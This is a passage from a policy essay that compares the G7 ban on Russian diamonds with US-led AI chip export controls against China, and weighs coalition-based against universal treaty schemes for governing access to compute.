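He has a point about the checks, since the G7 still relies mostly on documents. But Russia's market share does not make exclusion impossible. The other producers mine about 70 per cent of the world's diamonds by value, which is roughly the share that G7 consumers buy. If Russia mined half the world's diamonds, the G7 would find it harder to do without them. Moiseev's forecast that diamonds will become more expensive in G7 countries can come true only if the ban keeps many Russian stones out, which is hard to reconcile with the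 ministry's claim that the ban has failed.

The European Commission's figures do not show that the ban succeeded either. The Commission's guidance puts Russia's total diamond revenue at €4 billion a year, so even a perfect G7 embargo would not have removed all of it, although Cyprus Mail describes the measures as an effort to "deprive Russia of an estimated €4 billion in annual revenue". The coalition meets the Commission's condition for an effective ban, which was to cover most of the world's retail market, yet Russia still exported more than $2.5 billion of rough diamonds in 2025.

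The comparison with other exporters suggests that Russia's diamond industry lost an average of $250 million to $430 million a year in 2024 and 2025 because of the ban. Russia's oil and gas revenue was about $250 million a day in September 2023, the month IPIS used for its comparison. On these estimates, the industry's yearly loss was about what the state earned from oil and gas in one or two days.

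## Restricting access to AI chips, compared with banning diamonds

The G7 countries refuse to buy Russian diamonds, whereas a government that wants to keep an actor away from compute has to refuse to sell or rent it to them. This requires a coalition of suppliers. The main existing example is the controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines that the United States and a few allies have built up against China since October 2022.

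The diamond ban succeeds by reducing Russia's revenue, while a chip ban has to reduce the computing power China can get. If Russia has to sell a $100 stone for $90, the ban has achieved a tenth of its greatest possible effect on that sale. If a Chinese company pays a smuggler $45,000 for a $30,000 chip, it has less money but can train the same model. The higher price serves the ban's purpose only if it makes the company buy fewer chips. However, Russia could replace its lost customers with buyers outside the G7, whereas China has far fewer alternative sellers.

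### Who controls the supply

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has no factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes its chips and those of most of its rivals. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other companies outside China with factories close to TSMC's level. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from Samsung, its Korean rival SK Hynix and the American company Micron.

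Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. Nikon and Canon in Japan make older types.

A few companies in five places could stop most of the supply of AI chips. By contrast, twenty countries mine diamonds, and the largest producer is Russia, the country the G7 wants to exclude.

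The United States also depends less on its partners' consent than the G7 did. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology or software, which include practically all advanced chips. The G7 had no similar authority over diamond cutters in Surat. If TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan and a Singaporean distributor sells it to a Malaysian data centre, American law applies to the sale.

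### What American companies may sell to China

Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lower performance. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff before they continue to China.

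Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was China's own import controls. China issues import licences case by case, and most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

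Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Some of the chips may have come from resellers or from sales in other quarters, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

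China is turning down chips that the United States has agreed to sell. According to AsiaOne, it wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies' demand for computing power is growing. Beijing evidently expects the American licences to be unreliable, and it has some reason to. Congress is close to barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months through the AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills that its leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the package needed. The H200 would remain available case by case.

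### The Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese controls

The allies mainly restrict the machines that China would need to make its own advanced chips. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. According to Reuters, the Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018 but did not renew the licence after American pressure. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced machines of the previous type, which use deep ultraviolet light, and it widened that requirement a year later. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Neither government's rule names China as its target. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, to a list of customers that Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply.

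Each government restricts access to AI chips under its own law, as the G7 members do with diamonds, and for a similar reason. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older forum for coordinating such controls, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block its decisions.

Separate national laws leave gaps here too. Dutch and Japanese companies have continued to sell older chipmaking machines to China. American lawmakers want these sales to stop, and the MATCH Act is meant to press the allies to adopt matching restrictions. In July, Congress moved it into the defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The allies have more to lose than the United States from a stricter rule on machines, because China is one of ASML's and Tokyo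 Electron's largest markets. Belgium was in a similar position with the diamond ban because of Antwerp's diamond trade.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, could become a forum for settling such differences. Its members promise to cooperate on secure supplies of everything from minerals to data centres, but the declaration doesn't commit them to common export rules. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. India and the United Arab Emirates, two of the most important places in the diamond trade, joined in early 2026, although they had stayed out of the diamond ban. They have something to gain from membership because both want American chips, whereas the G7 had little to offer them for giving up Russian stones.

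The United States has been suspicious of Singapore despite its membership. In November 2026 it put Singapore on a list of five countries whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips.

### The two goods compared

| | Diamonds | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Twenty countries, with the excluded actor the largest | A few designers, one dominant factory company and one seller of EUV machines |
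| Identity marks | None, unless someone scans or marks the stone | A serial number and, in recent models, a secret key built into the chip |
| Processing | Cutting removes about half the weight and changes the shape | Server makers install the chip whole |
| Resale | Several dealers may own and re-sort a stone before it is cut | Server makers, distributors and data centres may each resell it |
| Stock already abroad | Keeps its usefulness indefinitely | Works for years, but newer chips overtake it |
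| Substitutes | Other countries' stones and laboratory-grown ones, which help the coalition's buyers | Older or Chinese chips in larger numbers, which help the excluded actor |
| Remote use | None | Anyone with an internet connection can rent the chip |

Most of these differences favour the chip coalition. An inspector who finds an Nvidia chip in Shenzhen can read its serial number and ask Nvidia who bought it, but an inspector in Antwerp has no one to ask where a loose polished diamond was mined.

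A chip's serial number does not help identify the models trained on it, because a finished model carries no mark of the hardware used to train it. In this respect a trained model is like a polished diamond. A company could train a model on smuggled chips, erase its logs and publish the model, and nobody could tell from the model alone which chips it had used.

Old stock is less of a problem with chips than with diamonds, which don't become outdated. A chip from 2023 still works, but each new generation does more computing with the same electricity, so an exemption for old chips loses its value within a few years.

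### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a Malaysian data centre, sending its data over the internet and downloading the trained model. The chip stays where the exporter said it would be, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Export law covers goods, software and technology, so BIS cannot easily license the rental itself, and the rule applies to the chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.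 The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and also when an operator takes on such a customer after buying the chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so a data centre can provide about 760 of them to Chinese companies before the rule applies. If those chips ran for a year at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

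The limit therefore allows useful work but not the training of a leading model at a single site. It also gives operators a reason to stay just below it, as the 0.5-carat threshold does for diamond cutters. The drafters anticipated part of this problem by counting together the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models or many small experiments.

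Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In softer guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had told bona fide operators that they did not have to stop existing operations. Morrison Foerster considers the new rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements open to challenge. The new rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration never enforced.

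*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would go elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so a Malaysian firm in Johor needs a licence for chips that an American competitor there can buy without one. Botswana made a similar complaint about Antwerp. The United States also consulted outsiders late, inviting comments only after the rule was in force.

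The rule had quick effects. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to press reports cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Server makers told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and banks suspended loans for related projects. A few sellers can change a trade within weeks when they fear losing their licences, but the G7 could not put that kind of pressure on thousands of diamond dealers.

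Export controls leave a large gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from China. Export rules do not apply because the chips never leave the country. Congress is considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export law to remote use.

The US government, which has to enforce the restrictions, is divided over chip exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick over them at a White House meeting in November, and BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Because the coalition is built on US law, it depends heavily on which US officials prevail in these disputes.

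### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. A chip can be checked remotely after it is sold, for as long as it is connected to a network, whereas a diamond leaves the importer's control at the sale.

The strictest version times a signal's round trip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

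The method has limits. Busy or roundabout networks slow the reply, so the verifier might be unable to rule out that a chip in Jakarta is in China, and it needs servers near every large cluster. A thief who extracted the chip's key could answer from somewhere else. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, so the exporter would have to investigate any chip that stopped replying. The check also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so an engineer in Hangzhou could be training a model on a chip in Johor that passes every test.

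In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly questioned whether the checks are feasible, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is plausible because chips with built-in keys can already do most of what the test requires.

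The bill might not require signals at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can prepare. The department could also choose company attestations, which would resemble the letter that American diamond importers upload to customs and would be about as hard to check.

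The committee's text gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, which would cover chips that companies export or transfer after that. It would not affect chips already smuggled into China.

### How many chips have reached China

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing that smugglers had probably diverted some of the company's chips, according to *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026), an Associated Press report published by BNN Bloomberg. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

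Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It relied largely on public reports, which show that smuggling happens but cover it very unevenly.

Nanos and colleagues estimate the total so far at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use. That is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips if each takes 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The estimate rests partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot fully check it. The basic method is to compare the number of chips that leave the factories with the number that data centres outside China report, a comparison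 nobody can yet make for polished diamonds.

They also use public trade figures. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Licensed H200s would also count as Taiwanese goods.

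Price helps to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips per server, that would be about 220,000 chips. The true number could be lower if some of the money was spent on ordinary servers, or higher because the figure leaves out other routes, including re-exports from the United States, which they think are the largest source.

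Prosecutors have also brought larger cases over AI chips than any publicly known case over Russian diamonds. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. That December, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which the smugglers had relabelled with a fictitious company's name. On the same day, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

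In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over a scheme that allegedly involved $2.5 billion in sales to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the group set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. If this is true, it supports Rehman's point about inspections and strengthens the case for using the chip itself to verify its location.

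Other cases are still under investigation. The Commerce and Justice Departments have been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, according to a CNN report described in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between it and Nvidia. It isn't yet clear how many of those chips went to China, and a data centre that kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers may not have broken any law at the time.

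### Chinese chips and Chinese models

China's own chips are the most important substitute in the long run. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The first figure is a forecast and the second is a plan, so neither shows how many chips Huawei actually made.

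Huawei's main chip, the 910C, has roughly four fifths of the H200's processing speed, so the 600,000 planned for one year would match about 480,000 H200s. If Reuters's figure is right, the chips waiting in Hong Kong have more computing power than that. Beijing's refusal to let them in suggests that China is willing to accept much less compute now to guarantee its own manufacturers a market.

Some of Huawei's early output also depended on a leak in the export controls. In 2024 analysts found a processor die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip. A Chinese design company had ordered it, apparently on Huawei's behalf. Since then, the United States has required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule limited the ways they can do so. The G7 places a similar burden on importers of rough diamonds, but TSMC has far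 fewer customers to investigate than inspectors in Antwerp have parcels to check.

Despite the controls, the best Chinese models are close to the best American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the strongest model whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) to calculate that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December.

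A gap in scores reveals little about compute, so it is weak evidence that the chip controls have failed. It doesn't show which chips a company used. Moonshot could have trained the same model on Huawei's chips, licensed H200s, rented servers or smuggled chips, and each would imply something different about the controls. It also doesn't show how large the gap would have been if China had been free to buy whatever it wanted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a shortage of money.

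In Raschka's own figures, scores follow compute only loosely. Amazon can buy nearly any chip it wants, yet its Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, was about six months behind the leading closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Skill, data and priorities evidently matter too. A company behind the leaders can also save compute by using published methods and training on the outputs of stronger models.

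Companies also need compute for more than training one good model. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips might match the rival's model a few months later and still be unable to serve as many users, run as many agents or try as many ideas for the next model. The comparison also omits the stronger models that the leading American companies have not released. To judge the controls, an analyst would need to know how much compute Chinese companies have in total, including what they rent abroad, and how much they would have bought without the controls.

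## Choosing between a coalition and a universal scheme for compute

A loose coalition already controls the supply of AI chips, under mostly American rules. The argument that a coalition is also the realistic way to keep an actor away from compute rests on five premises:

1. A universal scheme that decides by consensus cannot exclude one of its own members.
2. A few states control enough of the market to act without the rest.
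3. They can check compliance at a bearable cost.
4. They stay aligned.
5. The excluded actor has no good alternative.

How much each premise matters depends on whether the coalition wants to weaken an actor regardless of how that actor behaves, or wants the actor to change its behaviour and come back.

### Exclusion as a way to enforce rules

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that states can enforce international law without violence by denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation, which they call outcasting. Medieval Iceland enforced its law this way, and members of the World Trade Organization do so today. The paper responds to critics, who have often concluded that international law is not really law because it has no police force.

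One example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It limits how much of certain chemicals each member may produce and consume, and members may trade certain substances only with one another. If a member breaks its limits, the others can suspend its trading rights. Members punish violations through trade because retaliating by releasing more of the chemicals would hurt everyone. The Kimberley Process (KP) uses its ban on trade with outsiders in the same way.

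Economists studying free-riding arrive at the same tool. A country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own, so it is tempted to leave the cutting to them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that without penalties on outsiders, only coalitions that cut very little are stable, but small trade penalties can hold a large coalition together. Limits on dangerous AI also invite free-riding, because a country that ignores them still benefits from other countries' caution and gains a lead over those countries.

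Both theories require exclusion to cost more than compliance. For compute, the condition can take this form:

p × (1 − s) × L > C

L is what a country gains each year from the coalition's chips, and s is the share of that gain it could get elsewhere. C is the yearly cost of obeying the coalition's rules, and p is the chance that disobeying them leads to exclusion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips are worth $20 billion a year to a country and it could replace 40 per cent of that value if excluded. Exclusion would then cost it $12 billion a year. Following the coalition's rules would cost $5 billion, because the country would have to admit inspectors and give up its largest training runs. An outsider is certain to go without the chips, so joining would leave the country $7 billion better off. It might still cheat once it had joined. If cheats have a one in three chance of losing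 access, their expected loss is $4 billion, less than the cost of following the rules. To deter cheating, the coalition would have to raise that chance above 42 per cent. If the country could replace three quarters of the chips' value, exclusion would cost no more than following the rules, and it would have no reason to join.

The diamond ban falls far short of this condition if its purpose was to change Russian policy, because no government gives up a war to save its diamond industry a few hundred million dollars a year. The ban can still reduce Russia's revenue without meeting the condition.

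For the chip controls on China, C has no value, because the United States has not said what China could do to earn the chips that the United States withholds. The controls are meant to deny China compute, so s, the share that China can replace, matters most.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes rules that any country could satisfy. National regulators would oversee their own AI developers. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking that their oversight met common standards. The scheme would not cover military AI.

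Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. The plan is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that fall short. The certifying organisation could require countries to write the trade bans into law before it certifies them. A government that wanted to stop enforcing the bans would then have to change its law and risk losing its certificate. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, suggests that just a few major players could start the organisation.

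The import ban has the same weakness as the ban on polished diamonds. Suppose an engineer in an uncertified country uses a local AI model to design a valve, and a factory elsewhere builds it into a pump. A customs officer in Hamburg cannot tell from the pump which model helped design the valve. The officer would need a statement from the importer, who would need one from the factory, so the system would probably end up relying on signed declarations, as the G7's did. The ban would work better for AI services that companies sell directly over the internet, because the buyer knows who the seller is. The ban on chip exports is more promising still, because there are few sellers and each chip has a serial number.

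The organisation would also have to judge whether very different laws amount to the same standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some countries ban certain uses of AI outright while others permit them under conditions, and warns that an agreement drafted for one approach does not fit the other cleanly. The G7 members had this trouble even with a simple ban, which they implemented through five sets of border rules.

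### A treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, has a more drastic plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country.

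Members would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

Access to chips is also the reward for joining. Under the draft, members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to everyone else. The rule for chipmaking machines is stricter, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Even sales between members would need the consent of an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

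Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply the approach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the most advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the agreement as an example of a treaty with its own verification body.

The draft faces serious objections. Its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1, so developers would have to go back to smaller training runs than they carry out now. The limit would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years, far below the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues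 admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to find a large data centre.

As a last resort, the draft lets members use force against facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but attacking China or the United States would risk nuclear war. Each would therefore have to rely mainly on the other's interest in keeping the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

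### Vetoes in a universal scheme

The KP could not exclude Russia because doing so required Russia's consent. The Montreal Protocol can penalise a member even though nearly every state belongs to it, so the obstacle is the consensus rule, not the size of the membership. But governments accept a rule like the Montreal Protocol's most easily before they know which states it will penalise. The United States and China would know from the start that they were the most likely targets of any AI treaty, and each would want a veto.

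Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. To make up for this, the draft gives both countries all the treaty's monitoring data and lets each run its own intelligence effort.

The premise therefore holds for AI, but it matters less than it did with diamonds. A treaty between two rivals does not need the power to expel either of them, because if one cheats, the other can stop complying too, and the prospect of a renewed race may be enough to deter cheating. The G7 had no similar threat to use against Russia inside the Kimberley Process.

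### Control of the market

Russia kept most of its diamond sales because buyers outside the G7 could take its stones, so an importers' coalition needs nearly every buyer.

A suppliers' coalition can work with far fewer members if each controls a step that nobody can skip. The Dutch government alone can keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90 per cent in 2025, and think that only two or three of its plants could run the process behind most AI chips. Where several countries sell substitutes, as with older chipmaking machines, all of them have to refuse to sell, which is the problem the G7 faced with diamonds.

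This premise fits chips much better than diamonds. But controlling the supply of new chips does not give the coalition control over the chips China already has.

### The cost of checking

The diamond ban shows that checking can be cheap and still fail, since the G7 members settled for signatures on polished stones.

With chips, the effort depends on how small a cluster the coalition needs to find. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear how easy it is to find those with 1,000, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is therefore ambitious. They chose it because 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned one. A coalition that only wants to stop the largest training runs could set a higher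 limit and avoid most of the effort.

A seller that controls exports mainly needs to know where a chip is and who is renting it. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must also know what the chip is computing, and for now they usually have to visit the building that houses it to find out. An excluded country has no reason to let them in. Hathaway and Shapiro note that outcasting works poorly where violations are hard to detect, such as when ships discharge oil at sea. A coalition that shuts China out can still count the chips it sells, but it loses its best chance of learning what China does with the chips China already has.

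### Members that drift apart

Members of a coalition often agree on a target long before they agree on binding rules. In 1963 the UN Security Council called for an arms embargo against apartheid South Africa. The embargo was voluntary because Britain and France objected to punitive sanctions, and the Council took another 14 years to make it mandatory. Hathaway and Shapiro consider mandatory sanctions more effective on the whole, but harder to agree on. The G7 members agreed on a binding diamond ban but not on the evidence importers must show.

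Chip controls put more strain on a coalition than Nordhaus's trade penalties would, because a country collects revenue when it puts a tariff on outsiders but gives up revenue when it refuses to sell them chips. ASML and Nvidia lose customers, and their shareholders can see how much revenue that costs them. The American tariff on licensed chips for China also gives the US government a financial reason to keep allowing the sales.

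The other members also have little power over the United States. Hathaway and Shapiro describe how Antigua won a trade dispute over American restrictions on online gambling. Antigua gained the right to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year but had not used it when they wrote, probably because more than half its imports came from the United States. The Dutch and Japanese governments have more power than Antigua, but they could hardly punish the United States for approving chip sales to China while it presses them to stop selling machines. Of the five premises, I would trust this one least for chips.

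### China's alternatives

Russia found other buyers for its diamonds within a year, but China cannot replace TSMC or ASML that quickly. It has Huawei's chips, along with smuggled and rented ones, but together these fall well short of what its companies would buy if they could.

Exclusion also encourages the excluded country to build its own supply. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators largely agree more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. They would have reason to discourage curbs whether or not this was true, but Beijing has also turned away American chips that its companies wanted, which it would be unlikely to do just to support an argument. Still, China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the American controls of 2022, so some of the new supply would have come anyway.

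Hathaway and Shapiro point out that outcasting has little effect on a country with few ties left to cut, citing Burma under its military government. China is far less isolated, but each Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia one leaves the coalition with less to withhold. Whether restricting chips justifies this loss of influence depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. If they are a few years away, a chip shortage in China now may matter more than China's independence from foreign chips in the 2030s. If they are decades away, the coalition is giving up lasting influence for a lead that won't last until then.

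### Who is in, who is out and how to join

| | Present chip controls | Trager and colleagues' certification | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States, with the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan | Any group of states that agrees on minimum standards | The United States and China |
| Outsiders | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Countries without a certificate | Countries that do not sign |
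| How an outsider gets in | Case-by-case licences and bilateral deals | It meets the standards and obtains a certificate | It signs and opens its chip clusters to monitoring |
| What it gains | Whatever its licence or deal allows | Trade in AI goods and, possibly, chips | Chip purchases that members normally approve |

The present controls give outsiders the least reason to join. Buyers in Singapore need licences even though Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, so other governments may well wonder what they would gain from membership.

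Taiwan's status complicates any universal scheme. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as a province and would not accept it as a state party to a treaty. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty would need a similar arrangement. A coalition without China can deal directly with the government in Taipei.

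A wider scheme would have more legitimacy, which matters for practical as well as moral reasons. Trager and colleagues note that everyone has a stake in how governments manage AI, but not everyone has a real say. Some countries without a real say host data centres, and the coalition needs their records to find out who is renting chips. These countries could also turn to China, which formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. African diamond producers had much less to offer a rival scheme, but consulting them late still caused problems for the G7.

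### What the United States and China have agreed

A coalition that leaves out a major AI power can slow that power down but cannot bind it to a limit. Chip controls against China also don't limit what American companies train, even though those companies have the strongest models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A limit meant to apply to everyone therefore needs both countries to take part.

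Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The last one had taken place two years earlier, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. By mid-September the two sides had signed nothing, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The dialogue took place that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

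After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and regular talks, with the next round due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety, and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military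 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to verify, since a satellite cannot show whether an officer read a target list or approved it without reading it.

None of this limits either country's compute, but the incident channel resembles an early step in the plan by Scher and colleagues. Their plan would begin with declarations and secure communication between officials, then have each side announce its largest training runs in advance. Advance notice would be a sensible next request, because it would take little effort and each side could compare the other's announcements with what it knows about the other's data centres. But the two governments took from May to September to hold one meeting, so a treaty with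 inspectors is probably years away.

### A coalition that outsiders can join

A coalition can act now and still include everyone later. It could start with the countries that control the supply of chips, publish its conditions for membership and admit any country that meets them. The conditions would concern conduct: registering large data centres, identifying the companies that rent them, admitting inspectors and applying the same export rules. In return, members could buy chips without a separate licence for each sale.

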